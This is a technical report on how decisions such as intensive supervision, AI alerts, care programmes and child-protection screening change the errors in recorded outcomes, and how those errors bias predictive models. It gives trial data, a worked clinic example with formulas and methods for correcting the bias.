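| Seattle, Washington | 3.4 v 0.8 | 73% v 48% | 46% v 36% |
| Winchester, Virginia | 8.1 v 1.9 | 64% v 36% | 25% v 12% |
| Macon, Georgia | 16.1 v 17.7 | 100% v 96% | 42% v 38% |
| Ventura, California | 7.4 v 3.0 | 70% v 73% | 32% v 53% |

In Houston, violations differed by 48 percentage points between the two groups and arrests by 4. At the first four sites, the differences in violations were statistically significant, but none of the differences in arrests were. In Macon, where the two groups met their officers about equally often, nearly everyone in both groups had a violation. Ventura is the exception, with significantly fewer arrests under intensive supervision and almost no difference in violations.

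Drug tests are a form of closer observation because they reveal drug use that would otherwise stay hidden. Curfews and compulsory treatment sessions create violations that people without those conditions cannot commit. Returns to prison, another common measure of failure, depend on how officers and courts respond to violations. In Houston, 21% of the intensive group went back to prison for technical violations, compared with 4% of the control group. Washington State later barred prison as a punishment for such violations. Officials there believed that returns to custody had fallen while arrests had stayed about the same, but nobody had yet studied the change.

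The extra violations were mostly accurate records of broken rules, but many were probably false as a proxy for new crimes, which means that supervision raised α. At the sites in California and Texas, Petersilia and Turner found few significant correlations between a person's number of violations and number of arrests. Convictions following arrests did not differ between the intensive and control groups at any site. Doleac and LaForest (2022) reviewed the research and still considered it unclear whether technical violations predict future crime.

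But prison could hide a real link between violations and crime in these correlations, because someone imprisoned for a violation has less time in which to be arrested for anything else. At the end of the year, about 30% of the intensive group in Houston were in prison, compared with 18% of the control group.

The difference in violations in Houston does not show that intensive supervision led to more crime, but a developer who treated violations as a measure of offending would conclude that it makes people much more likely to offend. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that summarises research on such programmes, describes the difference as a negative effect of the programme, which is fair if the aim is to reduce violations.

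Arrests are a better guide to crime, but they are also a proxy, and officers who watch people closely may catch a larger share of offenders. Suppose, using invented detection rates, that routine supervision led to the arrest of 60% of those who committed a new crime and intensive supervision led to the arrest of 75%, with no mistaken arrests. The Houston figures of 40% and 44% would then mean that 67% of people reoffended under routine supervision and 59% under intensive supervision. A small rise in arrests is therefore compatible with a fall in crime.

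The lack of significant differences in arrests is also weak evidence that supervision had no effect on crime, because most of the sites were small. The sites averaged about 140 people, split evenly between the groups, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points. The evidence that supervision had a large effect on the recording of violations is much clearer.

### Tests that an AI model prompts

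Several recent trials have examined AI models that read a routine electrocardiogram and estimate whether a patient has a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, can confirm the diagnosis. Using such a decision-support model changes who gets a diagnosis, and so changes the data developers might use to train later models.

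*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, with 13,631 patients at a hospital in Taiwan. Doctors who were not heart specialists saw the model's results for a random half of the patients, with an on-screen alert if the risk was high. Within 30 days, 1.5% of these patients and 1.1% of the others had a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction. Among patients the model rated high-risk, the figures were 13.0% and 8.9%.

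The extra diagnoses were probably correct, because diagnoses in both groups were based on echocardiograms. The alerts could not have caused low ejection fraction, and random assignment should have made it about equally common in both groups, so the alerts lowered β. Among high-risk patients, clinicians found only about two thirds as many cases with usual care as with alerts. This comparison does not give β for either group, because nobody knows how many cases went undiagnosed in either.

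Comparing only the number of tests would have misled a developer looking for unequal observation here, because 17.1% of the alert group and 17.3% of the control group had an echocardiogram. Among high-risk patients, doctors who saw the alerts ordered slightly fewer scans, 231 for 629 patients compared with 248 for 583. But 34.2% of their scans showed a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% in the control group. The alerts seem to have helped doctors choose whom to scan, perhaps partly by prompting them to consult a cardiologist. In an earlier American trial by Yao and colleagues, alerts did increase scanning, from 38.1% to 49.6% of patients with a positive AI result.

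Deaths within 30 days were almost equal in the Taiwanese trial, at 4.3% with alerts and 4.5% without. We can learn very little about the extra diagnoses from this, because there were only about 27 of them in a group where nearly 300 people died, so even very effective treatment would hardly have changed the total. Tsai and colleagues had also chosen the size of the trial to detect a difference in diagnoses, and 30 days is a short time for treatment to work. They changed the main outcome too. The one they originally registered used a stricter threshold for low ejection fraction and a 90-day period, and they updated the registry only after the trial had ended. That change makes the result for diagnoses less convincing, but the result agrees with other trials. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*,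 combined the Taiwanese trial with Yao's trial and one from Nigeria and estimated that screening increased new diagnoses by 36%, with a confidence interval from 12% to 64%.

Introducing a tool doesn't always change the record. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes or to continue as before. Over the following year, the rate of newly recorded heart failure was 6% lower in the practices with stethoscopes (confidence interval: 14% lower to 2% higher). Because the interval rules out an increase of more than 2%, low statistical power cannot explain this null result.

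The likely explanation is that doctors seldom used the stethoscopes. They carried out 12,725 examinations in practices with about 702,000 registered patients, or fewer than two per hundred patients. Detection rates were higher when doctors used them, but doctors presumably chose patients they already had reason to worry about.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an English trial of a model that predicts atrial fibrillation. Among high-risk patients, 5.63% of those invited for testing and 4.93% of the control group received a diagnosis, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate was 9.41% among those who had the test. However, people who accept an invitation may differ from those who do not, so the comparison between tested patients and the control group is not randomized.

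A developer therefore has to define T precisely. If T means that a practice owns an AI stethoscope, the British trial suggests that the error rates are about the same under both options. If T means that a doctor examines a particular patient with the stethoscope, the error rates may differ considerably, and the trial's random assignment cannot show by how much.

Few trials measure both a record and the outcome behind it. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials and found limited evidence about outcomes such as deaths and strokes. Most of the reported benefits were in intermediate measures, such as diagnoses or the time needed to read a scan. Only seven trials had a low risk of bias, and a common concern was how researchers had measured outcomes.

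### Questions for the people who create the records

For most decisions, no trial of this kind exists, and the best source of information is the staff who do the recording. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, has a tool called RoB 2 for judging the risk of bias in randomised trials. A useful starting point is its question about whether measurement or ascertainment of the outcome could have differed between the groups. Ascertainment means finding out whether the event happened at all, and the guidance mentions extra visits to a healthcare provider as one reason it might differ.

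A test that is equally accurate for everyone can still find more cases in the group that is tested more. Ahmed and colleagues judged that all three of their trials had a low risk of bias in detecting low ejection fraction, because echocardiograms are objective. But the Nigerian trial's protocol required an echocardiogram for every woman in the intervention group. Ahmed and colleagues did rate that trial as having a high overall risk of bias, partly because of the required scans.

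A developer could put these questions to nurses, probation officers, caseworkers or the clerks who enter the codes:

- Could the way you measure this outcome, or find out that it has happened, differ between people who get the intervention and people who don't? (This is the RoB 2 question, adapted to everyday records.)
- What has to happen before this entry appears, and who decides whether each step goes ahead?
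- If someone had the event but did not get the intervention, how would you hear about it?
- Does the intervention come with rules, appointments or tests that can lead to an entry by themselves?
- Does the definition of the entry include an order, a referral, a prescription or a punishment that a member of staff chooses?
- When someone checks these entries against a better source, how many turn out to be wrong, and is that number different for people who got the intervention?
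- Have the rules for making the entry changed during the years that the data cover?

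## Calculating the error in a model that ignores the decision

A developer who has reason to think that the record's errors differ between the two options can calculate how far off a model's estimates could be. In an invented example, a clinic has 2,000 patients with the same recorded characteristics and enrols a random half of them in a programme to prevent heart attacks. Without the programme 30% of patients have a heart attack, and with it 15% do.

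Doctors miss many heart attacks among untreated patients but rarely diagnose one by mistake (β₀ = 0.40, α₀ = 0.05). Treated patients get far more tests, so doctors miss few of their heart attacks but make more false diagnoses (β₁ = 0.10, α₁ = 0.20).

### From true risk to recorded risk

Let rₜ(x) be the true risk under option t for people with characteristics x. The recorded risk again adds the real events that reach the record to the false entries:

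P(Yₜ = 1 | X = x) = (1 − βₜ) × rₜ(x) + αₜ × (1 − rₜ(x)) = αₜ + (1 − αₜ − βₜ) × rₜ(x).

Guerdan and colleagues start from this formula in their 2023 paper. They assume that everyone under the same option has the same error rates, and that αₜ and βₜ add up to less than 1.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heart attacks | 300 | 150 |
| Heart attacks that reach the record | 180 | 135 |
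| False diagnoses | 35 | 170 |
| Recorded heart attacks | 215 | 305 |
| Recorded risk | 0.215 | 0.305 |

The programme halves the number of heart attacks, but the record shows 42% more of them.

For each option, recorded risk is a linear function of true risk, equal to αₜ when the true risk is 0 and 1 − βₜ when it is 1. Recorded risk therefore lies between 0.05 and 0.60 for untreated patients and between 0.20 and 0.90 for treated ones. Even if the programme prevented every heart attack, the recorded risk for treated patients would be 0.20, barely below the 0.215 for untreated patients. The programme would have to cut the true risk from 30% to about 2% before treated patients had a lower recorded risk than untreated ones.

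Something similar seems to have happened in a trial that randomly assigned 18,882 men to a placebo or to finasteride, a drug that shrinks the prostate. Biopsies found fewer cancers in the finasteride group, but more aggressive, high-grade ones (5.8% of men, against 4.8% on placebo). Doctors made little use of the drug for prevention afterwards. But a biopsy samples only part of the gland, and it probably detects and grades tumours better when the gland is smaller. *Finasteride Does Not Increase the Risk of High-grade Prostate Cancer* used data from 500 men who had had their prostates removed, which allows more reliable grading. It estimated that 8.2% of men on placebo and 6.0% of men on finasteride had high-grade cancer, so the drug appeared to lower the risk.

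Redman and colleagues also estimated that if every man had had a biopsy, 4.2% of those on placebo and 4.8% of those on finasteride would have been diagnosed with high-grade cancer. If no biopsy graded a tumour too high, these figures imply that biopsies missed about 49% of high-grade cancers on placebo and 20% on finasteride. The men who had surgery were not a random sample, though. They were younger, for example, and the analysis could adjust only for recorded differences.

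Random assignment doesn't prevent this kind of error. It protects a trial against confounding but not against mistakes in measuring the outcome (Heng and Shaw, 2022, *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments*).

### What the naive model learns

A naive model learns how often people with characteristics x have an event on record, whichever option they received. With π(x) for the propensity, and assuming no hidden confounding, this is

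P(Y = 1 | X = x) = (1 − π(x)) × P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x) + π(x) × P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x).

The naive estimate is the average of the two recorded risks, weighted by how often similar patients received each option. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.215 + 0.5 × 0.305 = 0.26, which is too low for an untreated patient and too high for a treated one.

Collecting more data of the same kind would only make the clinic more certain of the wrong number. *Vaccine sieve analysis on deep sequencing data using competing risks Cox regression* (2025) reports simulated vaccine trials in which the laboratory classified infections more accurately in one group than in the other. In some of the simulations, an analysis that ignored this difference produced false findings of an effect, and did so more often in larger trials.

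The weights also introduce error when propensity varies. Suppose two patients have the same true risks as before, 0.30 untreated and 0.15 treated, but doctors previously enrolled 20% of patients like the first and 80% of patients like the second. The naive model gives the first patient a risk of 0.233 and the second 0.287, so the second looks more urgent only because doctors enrolled similar patients more often.

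A naive model can estimate the untreated risk correctly by accident. If doctors had enrolled 94% of these patients, it would estimate 0.30, the correct value, although hardly any of the data would come from untreated people.

### Correcting one problem at a time

The naive model ignores both the treatment and the errors in the record, and a developer might try to fix just one of these. A model trained on perfectly measured outcomes that still ignored treatment would learn the risk under past practice, the average of 0.30 and 0.15. A model trained only on untreated patients, with the record left uncorrected, would learn their recorded risk.

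The table compares estimates of the untreated risk, whose true value is 0.30. The last column changes only the record's error rates for treated patients, setting them equal to those for untreated patients (α = 0.05, β = 0.40).

| Model | Original example | Same error rates under both options |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.260 | 0.174 |
| Perfect measurement, treatment ignored | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Untreated patients only, record uncorrected | 0.215 | 0.215 |
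| Both problems corrected | 0.300 | 0.300 |

In the original example, correcting either error alone makes the estimate worse. Including treated patients lowers the average true risk by 0.075, because the programme works. Errors in the record then raise the average by 0.035, because there are more false diagnoses than missed heart attacks. These two effects partly cancel, so the naive model is off by only 0.04. Perfect measurement would remove the second effect and increase the error to 0.075.

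In the last column, both errors push the estimate down, so removing either one helps.

Whether a correction reduces or increases the error also depends on which risk the clinic wants to estimate. For the treated risk of 0.15, the naive estimate of 0.26 is too high by 0.11. Measuring the outcome perfectly but ignoring treatment reduces the error to 0.075, while training only on treated patients increases it to 0.155.

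A single correction therefore may or may not help, and the developer can't tell which without some idea of the error rates. In Guerdan and colleagues' 2023 simulations, separating patients by treatment without correcting the record improved accuracy in four of five settings. In the fifth, it did slightly worse than the naive model, but the difference could be due to chance.

### One pair of error rates for everybody

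A developer who knows the record is unreliable may look for a study of its accuracy. Such a study will usually report one α and one β for all patients. In the example, it would find 205 false diagnoses among the 1,550 patients without a heart attack, so α is about 0.132, and 135 missed diagnoses among the 450 patients with one, so β is 0.30.

To correct a recorded risk, the developer rearranges the formula, as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, do for noisy labels in general:

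true risk = (recorded risk − α) / (1 − α − β).

Correcting with the pooled rates changes the recorded 0.215 to 0.146 and the recorded 0.305 to 0.304. The true risks are 0.30 and 0.15 respectively, so the correction almost exactly swaps them. The clinic would conclude that its programme doubles the risk of a heart attack.

The accuracy study itself contains no mistake. Applying the pooled rates to the naive estimate of 0.26 gives 0.225, the true share of all 2,000 patients who had a heart attack. Checking the corrected model against the total number of heart attacks would therefore not reveal the problem.

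Ignoring the decision can produce an estimated risk above 100%. Guerdan and colleagues' re-analysis of the audit of health costs gives α = 0.37 and β = 0.38 for the full population, but 0.64 and 0.13 for patients enrolled in the care programme. By the formula, at least 64% of enrolled patients would have high recorded costs, even if none had high medical need. Correcting that 64% with the population's rates gives an estimated rate of high medical need of (0.64 − 0.37) / 0.25, or 108%. Enrolment was not random, so the gap in error rates may partly reflect which patients enrolled, but the population's rates don't fit the enrolled group.

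The same mistake can arise when researchers use a language model to label data. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines an automatic scorer that judged whether chatbots had made unsupported claims about things that do not exist. The scorer's overall F1 score, a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompt wordings. Each wording had only 48 responses, so chance could explain that range. A larger check gave firmer evidence. When a second language model relabelled the same 300 pairs of responses, a gap between two wordings fell from 9.3 percentage points to 2.3.

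Crayton calculates the signed error for an option as α × (1 − r) − β × r, the share of people with false entries minus the share with missed events. In the example, the error is −0.085 for untreated patients and +0.155 for treated ones. The recorded effect of treatment therefore differs from the true effect by 0.24, the difference between these errors, so a 15-point reduction in risk is recorded as a 9-point increase.

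Which group the errors fall in can matter more than how many there are. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated annotators labelling a drug's side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the analysis. The estimate was 0.37 when an annotator missed events mainly in the treated group, and 1.43 when one with similar accuracy missed them mainly in the control group.

### When the distortion does less harm

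Equal error rates under both options only shrink the recorded effect. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.40 for everyone, the clinic's programme would seem to lower risk by 8 points instead of 15. This still shows that the programme helps, but a clinic that only pays for programmes that lower risk by at least 10 points would wrongly reject it. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which is about testing the safety of AI-designed molecules, warns of a related mistake. A test meant to rule out a difference above some limit becomes too easy to pass when labelling errors shrink the difference.

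If the record contains no false positives and misses the same share of events under both options, the ratio of the risk with treatment to the risk without it is still correct, even though the difference between the two risks shrinks. When events are rare, even a low false-positive rate can distort the ratio, because false positives then make up a large share of the recorded cases. In the simulated vaccine studies of *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the estimated odds ratio was typically off by no more than 3% when miss rates were equal and there were no false positives. When 1% of uninfected people tested positive, it was typically 8% to 38% too high, which made the vaccine look less protective than it was.

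If the programme has no effect on heart attacks, there is only one true risk, and pooling the options does less harm. Suppose this risk is 0.30 for everyone in the example. The recorded risk is then 0.215 without the programme and 0.41 with it, and the naive estimate is 0.3125. Correcting that estimate with the pooled error rates (now α = 0.125 and β = 0.25) gives exactly 0.30. The correction works because every patient had the same chance of enrolment. But a developer who compared the two recorded risks would still wrongly conclude that the programme raised the risk by almost 20 percentage points.

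Some decisions require only a ranking. If the clinic has 100 places and wants to give them to the patients who would be at highest risk without the programme, it can use a model trained on the uncorrected records of untreated patients. For two people under the same option, the difference in recorded risk is (1 − α − β) times the difference in true risk, so the person with the higher true risk also has the higher recorded risk. For example, true risks of 0.30 and 0.20 become recorded risks of 0.215 and 0.16.

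The error matters more when the clinic uses a fixed cut-off. If it enrols everyone whose estimated untreated risk is above 0.25, an uncorrected model will leave out anyone whose true untreated risk is between 0.25 and about 0.36.

The ranking can also be wrong if error rates vary between people under the same option. Suppose a patient with an untreated risk of 0.25 sees doctors often, so the record would miss only 10% of heart attacks in such patients. This patient's recorded risk is 0.26, higher than the 0.215 recorded for someone with a true risk of 0.30. Menon and colleagues prove that the order stays correct under some kinds of variation, such as when both error rates are equal and rise as the true risk gets closer to 50%.

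Comparing people under different options is much more error-prone, because the line relating true risk to recorded risk differs between options. A treated patient with a true risk of 0.05 has a recorded risk of 0.235, higher than that of an untreated patient whose true risk is 0.30.

Ranking patients by how much they would benefit has the same problem, because the benefit is the difference in risk between the two options. The programme lowers the risk of the patients in the example by 15 points. Suppose it lowers another patient's risk by 20 points, from 0.60 to 0.40. This patient's recorded risk is 0.38 without the programme and 0.48 with it, so the programme appears to raise the risk by 10 points, compared with 9 points for the others. The clinic would therefore rank this patient last, although they stand to gain the most.

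## Looking for an outcome measure the decision does not affect

When a measure's errors differ between options, the simplest remedy is to find an outcome measure whose errors are the same for every option. It need not be very accurate. In the clinic example, the recorded diagnosis is wrong for 340 of the 2,000 patients and makes a helpful programme look harmful. Suppose the clinic counts emergency admissions for heart attack instead. In both groups, this count includes only 30% of patients who have a heart attack and, by mistake, 2% of those who do not. It is wrong for 346 patients, slightly more than the diagnosis, but it shows an event for 10.4% of untreated patients and 6.2% of treated ones, so the clinic can see that the programme helps.

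To estimate the true risks of 30% and 15%, the clinic would still need the measure's error rates, though it now has to find only one pair of these instead of two. It would also need nearly six times as many patients to show the benefit as clearly as with perfect measurement.

### Foster placement as a proxy for harm

The child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool gives each reported child a score from 1 to 20, which hotline staff see when they decide whether to screen a family in for investigation. The county Department of Human Services' page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. But the model's training data contain no direct measure of harm. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the model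 estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) explains why the developers chose foster care placement as the proxy. Placement is easy to observe, and they considered it a good sign of severe maltreatment. Hotline staff do not decide on placements, so they cannot make a prediction come true just by agreeing with it. The county also withholds the scores from investigators to keep a high score from influencing what they conclude about a family.

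These precautions do not stop the screening decision from directly affecting the record. If two children are in equal danger and staff screen in only one, the investigation can lead to that child's placement in foster care. The other child will normally not appear in the placement records unless a later call leads to an investigation. Placement records therefore miss a far larger share of the endangered children whom staff screen out than of those they screen in. Before the tool arrived, staff screened out 52% of reports.

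The developers trained the model only on screened-in cases, so it predicts placement if the agency investigates. They wanted to know the risk before the county steps in, which can be very different. For example, a child whom an investigator could protect at home has a low risk of placement if the agency investigates but a high risk of harm if it does not.

For screened-out families, the original tool had another score, the probability of a new call within two years. Of the children screened out between 2010 and 2016, 53% had such a call. But people call for many reasons that do not require protective services, and a county review found the score a poor guide to which families to investigate. At the end of 2014, after the period covered by the training data, Pennsylvania also required more people to report suspected abuse, and calls increased. Even if both scores had been accurate, the county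 could not have subtracted one from the other to find the effect of an investigation, because they predicted different events.

### Injuries treated in hospital

A child with a broken arm can arrive at an emergency department whether or not the agency has investigated the family, and hospital staff record the injury. The screening decision therefore has much less direct influence on injury records than on foster placements.

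Researchers checked the Allegheny scores against such records by linking data on 47,305 children reported to the county between April 2010 and May 2016 to visits at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They compared the 5% of children at highest predicted risk with the 50% at lowest risk.

| Reason for hospital visit | Highest-risk 5%, per 100 children | Lowest-risk half, per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
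| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The scores were not associated with visits for cancer, which maltreatment does not cause. If high-scoring children had used this hospital more for everything, they should have had more cancer visits too. But parents have little choice about taking a child with cancer to hospital, so this check cannot rule out that some families seek help more readily for minor injuries.

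The results are good evidence that the model predicts more than the agency's own behaviour. But the injuries occurred under past practice, so the results do not show what a child's risk would be with an investigation or without one.

Injuries are also a crude measure of maltreatment. In *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012), only 3.2% of 260,294 English hospital admissions of children under five with a fracture or an injury to the head or neck had a code related to maltreatment. Many maltreated children have no recorded injury. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, a study of infants with US public health insurance for people on low incomes, 70% of those diagnosed with maltreatment had no documented injury before the diagnosis.

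A developer could count only injuries that doctors attribute to abuse, which are closer to the target. But these are rare, even among the children with the highest scores. The attribution also depends on whether a doctor suspects abuse, and a doctor who knows that the agency has investigated a family may be quicker to suspect it. The broader measure is less exposed to this problem because the doctor only has to record the injury, such as a broken arm.

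### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records to test whether a similar tool made children safer. The trial took place in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could see a score that predicted each child's removal from home within two years. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The teams noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

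The table gives results from the February 2026 version of the paper. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if access to the score had no effect.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority visits | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
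| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

Diagnosed maltreatment is the closest of these to the target, but it was so rare that the trial had little chance of detecting a change. Grimon and Mills therefore combined all six measures into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures in advance but not the index, and a simple count of the visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). In January 2025, they had estimated that injuries fell by 29%. All six measures fell, which is encouraging, but they overlap because one visit can count toward several. The trial is moderate evidence that the tool reduced harm.

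The agency's own records showed no clear improvement. New reports about the same children fell by 5%, which could easily be chance, and the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from people working in education rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that new reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare and that outcomes from outside the agency are essential. Using outside outcomes is a sensible precaution, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the results from outside records differ from those in the agency's own.

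*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports clearer changes in agency records from a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, foster placements rose among the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Reports may have fallen because those children were safer, because people had less reason to report parents whose child no longer lived with them, or both. The extra placements would also make a model that predicts placement look more accurate, even if it had become no better at identifying children in danger.

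The agency can also affect hospital records. A caseworker may send a child to a doctor, who then finds an old injury. Grimon and Mills therefore began counting visits 30 days after random assignment, and starting immediately or after 60 days gave similar results. An investigation could also reduce hospital visits if parents stay away for fear of another report, since medical staff must by law report suspected abuse. The trial found no significant fall in hospital visits overall or in low-priority visits, which such parents would probably have avoided too.

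The trial was also protected against these problems because the teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the score. Any general effect of investigations on hospital use should therefore have been similar in both groups. A developer who compares investigated families with families who were not investigated does not have this protection, and would need to ask how investigations change the use of medical care.

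### Checking one model against several outcomes

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan et al.) recommends "outcome cross-validation", or training a model on one proxy and testing its predictions against others. Child protection agencies may record whether an investigator confirmed the allegation, whether the family received services, whether anyone called again and whether the child entered foster care. These records can share the same distortion, because the agency usually has to investigate before it can confirm an allegation or place a child. Predicting all of them may therefore be weaker evidence for a model than it seems. At least one measure should come from outside the agency, such as from a hospital.

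Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, study models whose proxy is biased between demographic groups. Suppose a developer has another measure that differs between groups only because the true outcome does. If people in two groups have the same model score but different rates of this measure, their true outcomes must also differ. Equal rates are less conclusive, because a noisy measure can hide a real difference.

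A developer can also check that a model does not mainly predict something it shouldn't. Critics of child welfare models, for example, have asked whether the models simply flag families who have more contact with social services. Coston (2026) proposes a statistical test for such concerns in *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms*. A model passes if its predictions fit every acceptable proxy better than they fit the unacceptable outcome. In an admissions example, the model passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender, but the test could not establish the same for race. Coston stresses that the test covers only one aspect of validity. If the decision distorts all the acceptable proxies, a model can pass by predicting the distortion.

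Chouldechova and colleagues describe an "oracle test", in which developers imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome without error and list the concerns that would remain. Hotline staff could not learn from a perfect prediction of foster placement whether a child was in danger, since placement is only a proxy. They also could not learn whether an investigation or other help could keep the child safe at home. More data or a better algorithm would not solve either problem.

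Likewise, even a perfect predictor of the clinic's recorded diagnoses would make the clinic's programme look harmful. This test takes little effort and can expose a bad proxy before anyone trains a model, but it cannot measure the size of the error.

### Calibrating a biased record

Sometimes the independent measures are too indirect to replace the record but could still help correct it. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this. One of its examples is a database of losses from natural disasters. Some counties are better than others at surveying damage, so reported losses can differ even when the real damage is the same. Readings from physical sensors do not depend on the surveyors. The paper calls such readings proxies, but this report calls them auxiliary measures, because the proxy in this example is the reported loss.

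Their basic model is

reported outcome = true outcome + δ × A,

where A is 1 if a record is biased and 0 if not, and δ is the size of the bias. Nobody observes A directly. The method estimates it in two stages, using neural networks that summarise data in a few hidden variables. The first network sees the auxiliary measures and background information, such as facts about the county, but not the reported outcome. It learns a summary of what really happened. The second network keeps that summary fixed and looks for a remaining pattern in the reported outcomes that bias could explain. The researchers then match each apparently biased record with apparently unbiased ones that have similar summaries. The average difference between them is the estimate of δ.

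The method assumes that the bias does not affect the auxiliary measures. If richer counties had both better surveyors and more sensitive sensors, the first network would count part of the reporting difference as a difference in damage. The method also needs biased and unbiased records of similar events. Vishnubhatla and colleagues tested it on artificial data and on data adapted from randomised trials, where they could build in the assumptions and a bias of constant size. In their case study of real disaster losses, they had no true values to compare with the corrected ones.

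A decision is harder to handle than a reporting bias because it can change the true outcome as well as the record. Suppose the clinic matched treated and untreated patients using blood tests taken before enrolment. The matched patients would have been equally ill at the start. But the difference in their recorded risks would still combine the programme's real benefit with the difference in recording errors, so the clinic could not treat all of it as bias.

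Tests taken after the programme could help to separate the two, since they would reflect any improvement in the patients' hearts. But this assumes that the programme affects the test results only through heart attacks or the changes in health that prevent them. The assumption would fail if a drug altered the blood marker without preventing heart attacks, or if only enrolled patients returned for the test.

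## Estimating the proxy's errors under each option

If the decision affects every available outcome measure, a developer has to estimate how often the record is wrong under each option and correct for those errors. The health-cost audit mentioned earlier shows how hard this is, even with data on nearly 50,000 patients.

### Health costs and medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a high-risk care management programme. The hospital wanted to find patients with complex medical needs, but the developers had trained the score to predict a patient's total medical costs over the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those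 above the 55th.

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score's 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models to predict total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

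The auditors did not examine whether costs reflected need differently for patients in the programme. Guerdan and colleagues examined this in 2023, using a synthetic dataset that the auditors had released in place of the real one to protect privacy. Its averages and correlations roughly match those of the real data. In the re-analysis, Y = 1 if a patient's costs were above the 55th percentile, and Y* = 1 if the patient's number of active chronic conditions was above the 55th percentile.

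| Patients | Number | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Guerdan and colleagues suggest that enrolled patients get closer medical supervision, which raises their costs whatever their need. If so, this is a real-world example of option-dependent measurement error. It would not overturn the audit's finding about race, because the auditors looked for a difference in the programme's effect on Black and White patients and found none.

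### Other explanations for the gap

Chance cannot explain the gap. Even if only 50 of the 452 enrolled patients did not have high need, the 95% confidence interval for their false positive rate would run from about 0.51 to 0.77. The use of artificial data probably doesn't explain it either. When Guerdan and colleagues ran the released data through the same synthesis software again, the rates for enrolled patients barely changed, to 0.65 and 0.14.

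A more serious problem is that the hospital chose whom to enrol partly by predicted cost. Take 100 patients without high need, 37 of whom will have high costs. Suppose the programme has no effect on anybody's costs, but the 37 are three times as likely to enrol as the other 63. High-cost patients will then make up 111 out of 174 enrolled, or 64%, which is the rate in the table. Among patients with high need, those with high costs would need to be a little over four times as likely to enrol as the others to produce the false negative rate of 0.13.

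Selection this strong is plausible. Patients in the top 5% of scores later had average costs of about $35,000 a year, compared with about $5,000 for patients with a median score. Doctors also knew things about their patients that are not in the data. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could account for the difference in error rates.

The 55th percentile is also a crude dividing line. According to the audit, enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample but had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, about two and a half times the average per person. Many of those with high need were therefore probably far above the line. Someone with five chronic conditions is more likely to have high costs than someone with two, with or without a care programme.

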